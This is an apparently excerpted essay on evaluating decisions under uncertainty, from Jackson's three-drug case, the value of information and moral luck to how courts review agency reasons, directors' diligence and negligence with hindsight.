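What people believe can also differ from what their evidence supports. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, imagines Jill, a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes B would be, and her evidence supports C. If we judged Jill by her beliefs alone, we would have to approve of her choosing B. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that people could then escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, however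 strong their evidence for it.

### Jackson's three drugs

Zimmerman based his example on one that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. In Jackson's version, Jill's patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

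Suppose partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −100,000. For simplicity, treat the relief from A as certain.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −100,000 | −49,950 |
| C | −100,000 | 100 | −49,950 |

Jill should clearly give A, although she knows that A is not the best drug. If someone later discovers that C was the cure, Jill will learn which drug would have been better, but she already knew that one of them would be.

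The example also rules out the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best. A has no chance of being the best drug, so under this rule Jill would toss a coin between B and C. Zimmerman's first, rough statement of his view, that people should do what is probably best, had this flaw. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) defends a refined version of the view that people should maximise expected value.

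Now suppose that a laboratory test can identify the cure, and that its expense and delay subtract 5 on the same scale. If Jill orders the test, she will give the right drug and get 100 − 5 = 95, whereas the best she can do without it is 80. The information is worth 20 to her before subtracting the 5, so she should order the test. Giving A without testing is now a fault of process, even though A is still the best drug to give if she doesn't test.

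Someone could instead call this a bad choice by counting "test first" as a fourth option. Under either description, an evaluator who compares only the three drugs will miss the mistake. If Jill knew about the test, she can't defend herself by citing the evidence she had, since that evidence favored testing. If she had never heard of the test, we have to ask whether a doctor in her position should have known about it.

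A less reliable test may be worth nothing to Jill. If the probability that B is the cure is p, giving B has an expected value of 100p − 100,000(1 − p), which exceeds 80 only if p is above 0.9998. If the test were right 99% of the time, she would therefore give A whatever the result. A test that is right 99.99% of the time would raise her expected value to about 90, so it would be worth about 10 and she should still pay 5 for it.

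We can use the same reasoning to decide what evidence someone should have gathered. The insurer's staff should have looked for other trials because searching would have taken little effort, a lot of money and many patients' health depended on the answer, and another trial could easily have changed the decision. They could have known all of this before looking. If we instead ask which missing facts turned out to matter, we will blame people for not looking in places where they had no reason to look.

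### When free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under certain assumptions, a person should never turn down free information. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson made an early version of the argument in 1931.

Suppose a person can choose an act a now, or first make an observation with possible results e. Good's theorem is that

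Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a),

where the sum is over the possible results and each maximum is over the available acts. The left-hand side is the expected utility of seeing the result and then choosing the best act in light of it. The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing now. The left can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. It is larger if there is some chance of a result that would make another act better than the one they would have chosen.

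With the perfect test, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 and the right-hand side is 80. With the test that is right 99% of the time, both sides are 80. The theorem concerns averages, so information can still do harm in a particular case. Even the test that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 will occasionally lead Jill to kill a patient who would have lived on A.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that making the observation has no downside in itself, such as reducing the person's enjoyment. Someone halfway through a detective novel may reasonably not want to know who the murderer is.

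Another assumption is that making the observation doesn't change the available acts or their results. Suppose two neighbors know that a flood will destroy exactly one of their houses, that each house is equally likely to flood, and that each is worth $200,000. They plan to share the loss, which would leave each with $100,000 for certain, and both prefer this to an even chance of $200,000 or nothing. If a free forecast tells them both which house will flood before they sign the agreement, the owner of the other house will refuse to sign. So both neighbors would rather not have the forecast.

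Good also assumes that people revise their probabilities correctly. The standard method is conditionalization: after learning e, a person's new probability for any claim is their old probability for it given e. A juror who can't help giving too much weight to gossip doesn't meet this assumption, and may do better not to hear it. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to people who learn something without becoming certain of it.

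Finally, the proof assumes that people maximise expected utility. People with Allais's preferences don't, and they may have reason to refuse free information. Suppose a woman prefers L3, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, to L4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first 34. If it isn't, she will get nothing either way. If it is, L4 will pay $2,400 for certain and L3 will carry a small risk of paying nothing, so she will choose L4, just as she prefers the sure $2,400 in the original problem. Accepting the offer would therefore give her $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and nothing on the others, which is the same as L4, and she now thinks L4 is worse than L3. Defenders of expected utility theory can treat this as a reason to reject her preferences, but she can reject the theorem instead.

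None of these exceptions applies to Jill. Her test has a cost, but we have already subtracted it.

### Whether Jill does wrong by giving A

Suppose again that there is no test. Almost everyone agrees that a good doctor would give A, but philosophers disagree about whether Jill does something wrong by giving it. *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay, 2010) describes the underlying dilemma of whether a person ought to do what is best given the available evidence or what is best given all the facts, since these are often different acts. Jackson and Zimmerman think that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs or evidence, while G. E. Moore and Peter Graham think it depends on the facts.

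Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* introduces the dispute with a case in which Chen can turn on a light to help Gomez find her wallet. Unknown to Chen, doing so will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. On behalf of the fact-based view, Graham answers that Chen acts wrongly if she turns on the light but is not to blame, like someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Chen would even be to blame for leaving the light off, because as far as she knows she would be refusing to help for no reason.

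This separation of wrongness from blame works fairly well for Chen, who doesn't know about the bomb. Jill's case is harder because she knows that A isn't the best drug. We can set out Zimmerman's argument in three premises:

1. A conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong.
2. If Jill is conscientious, she will give A.
3. If the fact-based view is true and Jill accepts it, she will believe that giving A is wrong, because she knows that another drug would be better.

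If all three are true, the fact-based view is false, because a conscientious Jill who accepted that view would both give A and refuse to give it.

Graham rejects the first premise, and a reviewer of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains how someone could do so. Conscientious people normally avoid acts they know to be wrong because they can usually identify one that isn't. Jill can't, so she may knowingly do something wrong for fear of doing something worse. If we measure how wrong an act is by how far it falls short of the best one, A is certain to be wrong by 20. B has an even chance of being wrong by 100,100, so its expected wrongness is 50,050.

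On this measure, the two views always recommend the same act. An act's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best available result minus the expected value of the act. The first term is the same for every act, so minimising expected wrongness is the same as maximising expected value. The choice between the views therefore doesn't affect which drug Jill should give, but it may affect what she should think afterwards, for example whether she has wronged John, even slightly, by leaving him with part of his rash.

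Some critics think the fact-based view does give Jill bad advice. Kiesewetter argues that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill believes she ought to give whichever drug is in fact best, she must also believe she ought not to give A. To be rational, she would have to avoid A and risk John's life to cure a rash. Fox argues more generally that no normative theory could correctly guide action if the fact-based view were true.

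Graham replies with the example of a selfish person who comes to accept hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. This person can work out how much pleasure each act might bring him and use a reasonable decision theory to choose. He has then used hedonism to decide, although hedonism does not make his well-being depend on his evidence. Jill can use a fact-based moral theory in the same way. Someone might object that the choice also depends on the decision theory, but applying any moral theory requires some kind of reasoning, even if only logic.

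This shows that a fact-based theory can help people decide, but it doesn't fully answer Kiesewetter. If Jill ought to give A, and giving A is morally wrong, Graham needs to explain what kind of "ought" this is. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, reports that Graham first called it a pragmatic "ought", which is relative to a person's goals. The devil could use this "ought" to conclude that he ought to cause a plague rather than an earthquake, because the earthquake would hurt fewer people. Smith objects that Jill ought to give A even if she doesn't care what happens to John. Graham later made the "ought" relative to the goals Jill should ideally have, but Smith replies that these goals are moral, which makes the "ought" moral too.

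Smith thinks a moral theory needs an upper level of principles about which acts are right given the facts, and a lower level of guides for people who can't tell which acts those are. Giving A is then wrong by the upper level and right by the lower one. Zimmerman rejects such answers because Jill wants to know which drug to give. If an adviser tells her that she ought to give one drug in one sense and a different drug in another, she will ask which "ought" she should act on.

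That is a good reply on behalf of someone who has to act, and Smith can answer it by telling Jill to follow the lower level. The reply is weaker when we evaluate a decision afterwards, because an evaluator doesn't have to give John a drug and can consistently hold both that A was the right choice on Jill's evidence and that C would have been better. Evaluators who disagree about whether Jill was justified should therefore check whether they are using the same standard.

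### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This seems true, and it is certainly good advice. But if what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she has when the colleague speaks, the statement is false, because that evidence still favors A. Kiesewetter, who defends an evidence-based view, considers this one of the most serious problems for that view. Jill also doesn't seem to be asking what her own evidence supports when she asks what she ought to do, since she could work that out without help.

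Kiesewetter's solution depends on when Jill has to act. She will give the drug after the conversation, when her evidence will include what her colleague told her, so the colleague is right about what she ought to do then. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) argues that Zimmerman can't explain advice as well because he makes obligations depend on the person's present evidence.

This solution doesn't cover people who can't pass on what they know. If the colleague is watching Jill on a screen and can't contact her, the colleague may still exclaim that she ought to give C. The fact-based view explains this easily. A defender of the evidence-based view can say that the colleague is only expressing a wish, as someone watching a horror film might insist that the heroine ought not to open the door.

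The way people give advice doesn't clearly support the fact-based view either. The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) points out that advisers with only partial information also use "ought". If the colleague has a test result that identifies C, and the test is right 9,999 times in 10,000, the colleague will tell Jill that she ought to give C. If the test is wrong this time, the colleague's statement was false on the fact-based view, even though it was the best advice anyone could have given.

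In *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, Humberstone suggests that people who openly discuss what someone ought to do should take the perspective of everyone the discussion can influence. For Jill and her colleague, this means using their combined knowledge, which explains why the colleague should correct her and why neither can appeal to facts unknown to both. Once John has taken A, however, no discussion can influence that choice, so the suggestion doesn't settle how to evaluate it.

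The blog post goes further and suggests that the two sides may not disagree. A conscientious Jill ultimately wants John to do as well as possible, which depends on the facts. She decides based on her evidence because that gives her the best prospect of helping him. If both sides accept these two points, they may have no dispute left.

Graham thinks there is a real question because a conscientious person's ultimate concern is to avoid acting wrongly. The post questions this with an example. Suppose you will soon be able to help people a lot, help them a little or do nothing, and you have good evidence that you will wrongly choose to help only a little. If you lose the chance to help at all, through no fault of your own, you will not have acted wrongly. Someone who ultimately cared about not acting wrongly would have a reason to welcome losing the chance, but a conscientious person would think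 it was bad news. This is a good reason to think conscientious people care more about what happens to others than about whether they themselves act wrongly.

### Gauguin's gamble

Jill can defend herself as soon as she gives A, whatever happens to John. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that some people can't defend their choice when they make it, because only success could justify it. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* describes his main example, a fictionalised version of the painter Paul Gauguin. The real Gauguin abandoned his wife and five children in 1885 to paint, and later moved to the South Seas. He couldn't have been sure that he would become a great artist.

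Williams thinks Gauguin could not have justified himself in advance. A rule that people may leave their families if they are convinced of their own genius would also excuse many people who are wrong about their talent. Only success as a painter could give Gauguin a defence, and even then his family need not accept it. Not every failure would show that he was wrong to go, though. Years of bad painting in Tahiti would, but if an injury on the voyage stopped him from painting, nobody would learn whether he was right.

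Someone who judges decisions by the evidence at the time can reply that Gauguin took a gamble. Suppose he had a 1% chance of becoming a great painter, and his paintings would then do 50 times as much good as his leaving did harm. Taking the harm as 1, the expected value of leaving was 0.01 × 50 − 1 = −0.5, so it was a bad gamble even if he won. If the paintings would do 200 times as much good, it was a good gamble even if he lost, at least for someone willing to add up benefits and harms this way. Williams can fairly answer that nobody could have known these numbers. But Gauguin wasn't completely ignorant, since he had already exhibited with the Impressionists, and he could have gathered more evidence by painting for another year before he left.

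The fact-based view comes closer to what Williams wants. If Gauguin already had the talent when he left, his later paintings were evidence of it. This also explains why an injury would leave the question open, because it would reveal nothing about his talent. But then his success only showed people that the choice had been justified, and did not itself justify it.

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, agrees with Williams that luck affects our moral judgments. He describes a view he associates with Kant, that a lucky result can't vindicate an act we would have condemned if it had turned out badly. Nagel says this view seems wrong, but he thinks we have no satisfactory solution to the problem behind it.

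Even so, Nagel doubts that Gauguin is a case of moral luck. If success changes how Gauguin feels about his life but doesn't allow him to justify himself to others, this shows only that his deepest feelings need not be moral. If success did justify him morally, he could have said beforehand that leaving would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't, and he would have been uncertain only about which would happen.

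This reply weakens the claim that justification can be purely retrospective. If the conditional is true, it was already true when Gauguin left, and other people could have challenged it then. His wife might have denied that any number of good paintings would make up for leaving five children in poverty. If she was right, his later success didn't change that. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, is more sympathetic to Williams and broadly accepts his conclusions, with corrections. Rosell distinguishes the moral justification of Gauguin's choice from its rational justification, and his success may matter more to the second.

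Careless drivers are a better example of luck affecting moral judgment. In *Moral luck*, Nagel (1976) discusses a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, we will blame him far more than a driver who had the same evidence and made the same mistake but met nobody.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* distinguishes several things that luck might affect, including what people are responsible for, whether their acts were justified, and how good or bad they are. Only one of the drivers is responsible for a child's death, but it doesn't follow that the other was more justified in neglecting his brakes. Gauguin is responsible for great paintings because he left, and we can be glad they exist without thinking he should have gone. A man who misses his train out of laziness and meets his future wife on the next one may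 be glad he was lazy, but he still had no good reason to keep his friends waiting.

### What a fully informed person would want

Among other things, Gauguin didn't know what living as a painter would be like or whether he would come to value it. Some philosophers propose judging such a choice by what the person would have wanted if they had known all the relevant facts. These full-information accounts fit naturally with the fact-based view. For example, a fully informed Jill would want John to have the drug that cures him.

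In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon only because her father admired surgeons. Her desire is not rational in Brandt's sense if it would fade once she fully appreciated the hours, the work and her reason for wanting it.

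Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so those are better for him.

Railton's version allows for the limitations of the person who has to act. A chess grandmaster might choose a sacrifice that requires ten precise moves to follow up, but she would want a beginner in the same position to play something simpler. An informed adviser can likewise take into account that the actual person is impatient or easily discouraged.

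David Sobel (1994) objected that it is unclear how anyone could be fully informed about very different lives. A description may not be enough, since a person can read a lot about life in a monastery without knowing what it would be like to live there. But if the person has to experience each life, the order will matter. Someone who enters the monastery after years of luxury may find it bleak, while someone who starts in the monastery may find the luxury empty. Both have experienced the same two lives, but they may disagree about which is better.

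One could try to avoid this by having the person forget each life before starting the next and then remember them all at once. But it is hard to predict how anyone would react to that, or to see why we should trust their reaction. Some lives also depend on not knowing about others. Someone who remembers living in a modern city can't fully experience growing up Amish and never seriously considering leaving. Sobel also suggests that a fully informed self might see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

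Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether the informed person's wishes have any authority over the actual person. Suppose a shy woman is wondering whether to become an actor. To know what acting is like for people who love it, her informed self might have to stop being shy, at least for a while. But her shyness is one of the main reasons acting might be bad for her. If learning all the facts would change her character, she can reasonably ask why she should follow the preferences of the person she would become.

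A defender of full-information accounts could count only information that people can take in without changing their character. We would then have to decide which changes are acceptable, and we couldn't do this by asking what the informed person wants, because that depends on which changes we allow. The defender could also trust a preference only if the person would have it whatever order they learned the facts in. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together, raises a similar question, since the result may depend on where people start.

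Lonnie would pass the test of order, because he wants to feel better and would choose water whether he first learned about the dehydration or the milk. Jill would pass too, but Gauguin might not. If he first imagined the life of a painter, he might think a stockbroker's life was wasted, and if he first imagined his children growing up without him, he might not want to paint at all. In that case, there is no single answer to what he would have wanted if he had known everything, so we can't use it to judge whether he was right to leave.

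## How courts review reasons and procedure

Judges often have to evaluate decisions that the law leaves to other people, such as officials, company directors and doctors. They usually consider what the decision maker knew or should have found out, and sometimes only the reasons the decision maker gave. They don't ask what the decision maker would have wanted if they had known everything.

### The reasons an agency gave

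When an American court reviews a decision that Congress has left to a government agency, it considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Lawyers call this the Chenery rule, after the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

A utility company needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation plan. While the SEC was considering its plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. Under the plan, these would have become shares with a book value of about $1.16 million in a new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

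The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC's lawyers argued instead that managers have so much control over a reorganisation that letting them trade during one is dangerous even if they are honest. The Court accepted that the SEC could have acted on that ground, but sent the case back because the SEC hadn't. In 1945 the SEC reached the same result, this time relying on the aims of the statute and its own experience with reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

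This may look like a waste of four years. Appeals courts don't treat lower courts this way; they affirm a trial judge's correct result even if the judge reached it for the wrong reason. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, points out that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

The difference is who has the authority to supply the missing reason. An appeals court can correct a trial judge's legal mistake itself. But Congress had left it to the SEC to decide whether managers should trade during a reorganisation, and judges who decided that would have been making policy in its place. The Supreme Court compared this to a case that depends on a fact only a jury can find, even if the fact seems obvious to the judges.

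### When a decision is arbitrary

An agency that gives its reasons on time may still give bad ones. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading case on what counts as a bad reason, the Supreme Court listed four faults that make an agency's decision arbitrary. The examples below are for an agency that regulates car safety.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Relying on a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider | The agency rejects airbags to help a senator's friend who makes seatbelts |
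| Ignoring an important aspect of the problem | It drops a rule on airbags and seatbelts without discussing airbags |
| Giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it | It writes that airbags don't save lives, when its own tests found that they do |
| Reaching a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise | It predicts that people will drive safely only if their cars have no restraints |

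The second example is close to what happened. The agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. After most manufacturers chose the seatbelts, the agency decided that these wouldn't protect people effectively and cancelled the whole requirement. But this reason applied only to the seatbelts. The agency had earlier found that airbags were effective and worth their cost, and it never discussed requiring airbags alone.

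A court can find this fault without deciding whether cars should have airbags, just as a teacher can see that a proof skips a step without knowing whether the theorem is true. But judges need some view about which aspects of a problem are important, so the test leaves room for them to apply their own preferences without saying so.

The Supreme Court applied the test to a much larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Under a program called DACA, the government had agreed not to deport about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children. The agreement lasted two years, could be renewed, and let them apply for permission to work. In 2017 the Attorney General advised that the program was illegal, and Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended it.

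The Attorney General's advice relied on a lower court's ruling about a similar program. That court had objected to work permits and other benefits, not to the promise against deportation. Duke could therefore have ended the benefits and kept the promise, but her memorandum didn't discuss this option. It also didn't discuss people who had relied on the program when they enrolled in degree courses, bought homes or started businesses. The Supreme Court set aside her decision because she hadn't considered these two issues. It added that the department could legally end the program and might reasonably conclude that other concerns outweighed people's reliance.

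### Reasons supplied later

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the department had given more reasons. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote that the program was at least legally doubtful and that ending it also made sense for policy reasons, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law. She added that people's reliance on the program did not outweigh these reasons.

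The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, the agency can explain its original reason more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons and follow whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had written that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision, so she was limited to Duke's reason, which was that the program was illegal.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that making the department decide again was a useless formality. He thought the ban on late reasons should apply to lawyers defending an agency in court, not to the head of the agency. The majority answered that late reasons are a problem whoever gives them. If an agency could add reasons during a lawsuit, its opponents would have to keep responding to new arguments, and the public couldn't tell whether the new reasons were sincere or just convenient. Eidelson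 (2020) defends this part of the ruling in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, though he had co-written a brief for one group of challengers.

Kavanaugh has a point that Nielsen could have announced a new decision in the same memorandum by changing a few words. But the majority's rule is easier to defend as a policy for all agencies, for the same reason that we should judge the piano seller's rule and not a single sale. Officials who know that only their first set of reasons will count have to think of those reasons before acting, instead of leaving that to the lawyers afterward.

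The rule doesn't ensure that the stated reasons are the real ones. In 2019, as Lawfare recalls, the Supreme Court found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext. To discover that, the Court had to look beyond that reason to how the government had actually made the decision.

### When an error makes no difference

Courts have to decide what to do when an agency has made a mistake but would probably have reached the same result without it. The Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) concerned companies that wanted to sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping young people from buying these products would be "critical". It then rejected the companies' applications without reading their plans. The FDA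 argued that not reading them did no harm, because it had since read very similar plans from other companies and had rejected their applications too.

Under the Chenery rule, a court that finds an error in an agency's decision should normally send the decision back. This conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs these cases, which requires courts to consider whether an error was harmful. The lower court had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test as too strict. For example, if only one of the many findings an agency relied on is wrong, and the mistake clearly had no bearing on the decision, a court needn't send the case back.

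The Court also thought the FDA might be going too far in the other direction, because little would be left of the Chenery rule if judges could uphold a flawed decision whenever they expected the agency to repeat it. The Court didn't decide whether the FDA's error was harmless. It sent the case back to the lower court, and The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) observes that the Court gave little additional guidance. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, writing on the blog Notice & Comment, credits the Court with laying out the conflict clearly. He notes that in earlier cases it had discussed each rule without mentioning the other.

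Suppose the FDA ignores the plans of 100 companies, and that reading them would change its decision in 5 cases. Each company would have a 95% chance of losing even if the FDA read its plan. If courts order a new decision only when a different result is more likely than not, all 100 companies lose, including the 5 that would have won. If courts order a new decision every time, those 5 win, but the FDA also reads 95 plans that don't change its decision. Which is worse depends on how long it takes to read a plan and how much harm a wrong refusal does. Jill faced the same comparison when she decided whether to order a test, but here the FDA would do the reading and the companies would get most of the benefit.

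In England and Wales, by contrast, a statute has since 2015 required judges to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the error. They can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Under that test, all 100 companies would probably lose. But judges may be too sure of what would have happened without the error. Robert Megarry, an English judge, warned in 1969 that cases which look open and shut sometimes turn out not to be.

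The two countries are closer on reasons given after a decision. In a 1995 case, Westminster City Council had refused to house the Ermakov family because it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed them in Greece, as they claimed. In court, a council officer said that he had believed them but thought they could reasonably have stayed there. The Court of Appeal wouldn't let the council replace its original reason, and annulled the refusal.

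### How closely to review a report

Some laws require a process but leave the decision open. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 makes federal agencies report on the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that reports serious damage can still approve the project if it thinks the benefits are greater.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approves railways held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a report of more than 3,600 pages. The board mentioned in the report that the railway might lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse those effects. An appeals court annulled the approval for this reason.

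All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the decision requires courts to defer substantially to agencies and narrows what agencies have to study. The board didn't have to analyse drilling and refining, because these were separate projects that it had no power to regulate. More generally, courts should accept an agency's choices about a report's length, detail and scope if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

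The Supreme Court added that a gap in a report is not always a reason to annul the approval, at least when a court has no reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study. This is easier on agencies than the usual practice of sending a flawed decision back, but how much easier depends on how courts read "might". A 5% chance that the board would have changed its mind could be enough to send the case back, or too small to matter. Commentators at Columbia Law School were unsure whether the Court had clarified the existing standard, changed it or announced a new one.

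Agencies have discretion over their reports partly because someone has to decide when to stop investigating, just as an adviser has to decide when to stop searching for counter-arguments. But an agency that wants to approve a project may stop just before it finds evidence against it. A court that defers to the agency will catch this only if the stopping point is plainly unreasonable.

### Company directors

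Company directors get more freedom than agencies and don't usually have to publish their reasons. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. Shareholders who sue have to overcome this presumption, for example by showing that a director had a personal interest in the decision. If they can't, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise.

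One argument for the rule is that directors would otherwise be too cautious. Suppose one project is certain to earn $1 million, and another has an even chance of earning $10 million or losing $4 million. The second is worth $3 million on average, and shareholders who own small stakes in many companies will want the directors to choose it. But directors who might have to repay the $4 million, and would keep little of the $10 million, will choose the first. They will be even more cautious if they expect judges to show outcome bias and treat any loss as proof of carelessness.

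The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, and he arranged to sell it to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, about 48% above the last trading price of $37.25. The board approved the sale in September 1980 after a two-hour meeting at which Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. They also didn't ask how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55, which he had based on how much a buyer could borrow and repay rather than on what the company was worth.

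The court held by 3 to 2 that the directors had been grossly negligent. They might have been right that $55 a share was a good price, but they had done almost nothing to find out. The price was far above the market price of $37.25, but the market price is what investors pay for a few shares, and a buyer may pay much more to control the whole company. If Trans Union was worth $65 a share, $55 was a bad price. A large majority of shareholders had approved the sale, but in the terms used earlier, they had accepted it without being given good reason to. The directors hadn't told them how little the board knew about the company's value, so the court gave the vote no weight.

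What the directors would owe still depended on the result. The court sent the case back for an estimate of the shares' fair value, and the directors would have to pay damages only if it was above $55. They settled for $23.5 million before anyone made that estimate. In 1986 Delaware changed its law to let companies protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions if shareholders agree. Many companies did this, so directors will seldom have to pay, although a Delaware court can still criticize a board for failing to inform itself.

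### Judging precautions after an accident

In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone took reasonable care against the risks they could have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a city can prevent a flood by paying someone $100,000 a year to watch a bridge, and the flood would do $1 million of damage. The city should pay if the chance of a flood in a given year is above 10%. The formula requires the probability as it looked before the flood. Afterwards everyone knows that the flood happened, and a court that used a probability of 1 would find almost any missing precaution negligent.

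In the 1954 English case *Roe v Minister of Health*, two men sued over a spinal anaesthetic that had paralysed them in 1947. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which probably seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors knew about this danger by the time of the trial, but Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The men lost because doctors hadn't known about the danger in 1947.

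In 1995 the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment that tested whether people can follow this instruction. Some participants decided, in an imaginary hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others read parallel evidence in an imaginary trial, after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. About three-quarters of the people at the hearing thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but 57% of those at the trial found the city negligent. People at the trial also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been.

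A third group heard the trial evidence with an instruction designed to reduce hindsight bias. The instruction made no significant difference, and 56% of the group found the city negligent. Other remedies might still work, and the participants decided alone, without a jury's discussion. But the result is troubling. Because negligence is a serious accusation, we would expect people to be less willing to find the city negligent than to say that a precaution was worth buying, but they were much more willing.

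Some legal rules reduce the effect of hindsight without asking jurors to ignore what they know. American federal courts generally don't let an injured person use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, and in most states a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice has a strong defence. Jurors can check what other doctors did at the time more easily than they can imagine how likely the harm would have seemed. The business judgment rule goes further by keeping courts from judging the decisions behind most business losses. As a result of these rules, some careless directors avoid liability, as do doctors who followed a bad practice common throughout their profession.

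### Paperwork, delay and weak reasons

Critics say that judging reasons and procedure mostly produces documents. Justice Hugo Black made this complaint in his dissent from the 1943 SEC decision. He wrote that the Supreme Court could make the SEC "use more words", but that these would hardly make its purpose clearer. The SEC's second order gives him some support, since it left the managers in the same position as the first. The law professor Daniel Fischel attacked *Van Gorkom* on similar grounds. He expected boards to respond by paying investment banks for opinions that a price was fair, whether or not these helped anyone decide.

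Delay is a more serious problem than paperwork. In the railway case, the Supreme Court complained that strict review had made agencies write ever longer reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that opponents used the law to block even wind and solar farms. The board approved the railway in December 2021, but construction had not begun by May 2025. Congress had already responded in 2023 by limiting most environmental reports to 150 pages and two years of preparation.

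The defence of reviewing reasons is that officials sometimes can't give a good one when they have to. After the Supreme Court rejected its explanation for the citizenship question, the government dropped the question from the 2020 census. After *State Farm*, the government brought back the requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, although it offered to cancel it if enough states made people wear seatbelts. In a more systematic 1990 study of federal appeals, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that when courts sent decisions back to agencies, the challengers won major changes about 40% of the time. So agencies often do more than reissue the old decision with better reasons. The figure doesn't show that the new decisions were better, though, and it leaves out the resources agencies spent on reports they wrote only in case someone sued.

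The delay that follows such a ruling can also decide the outcome. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the Chenery rule would restrain the administration, since the department could try again to end DACA. But the department still hadn't ended the program when the administration left office in January 2021. For the people DACA protected, a ruling about missing reasons had the same effect as a ruling in their favor, at least for a time. The railway's supporters lost nearly two years to the same kind of ruling, which the appeals court made in 2023 and the Supreme Court reversed in May 2025.

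## Whether a choice survives new arguments

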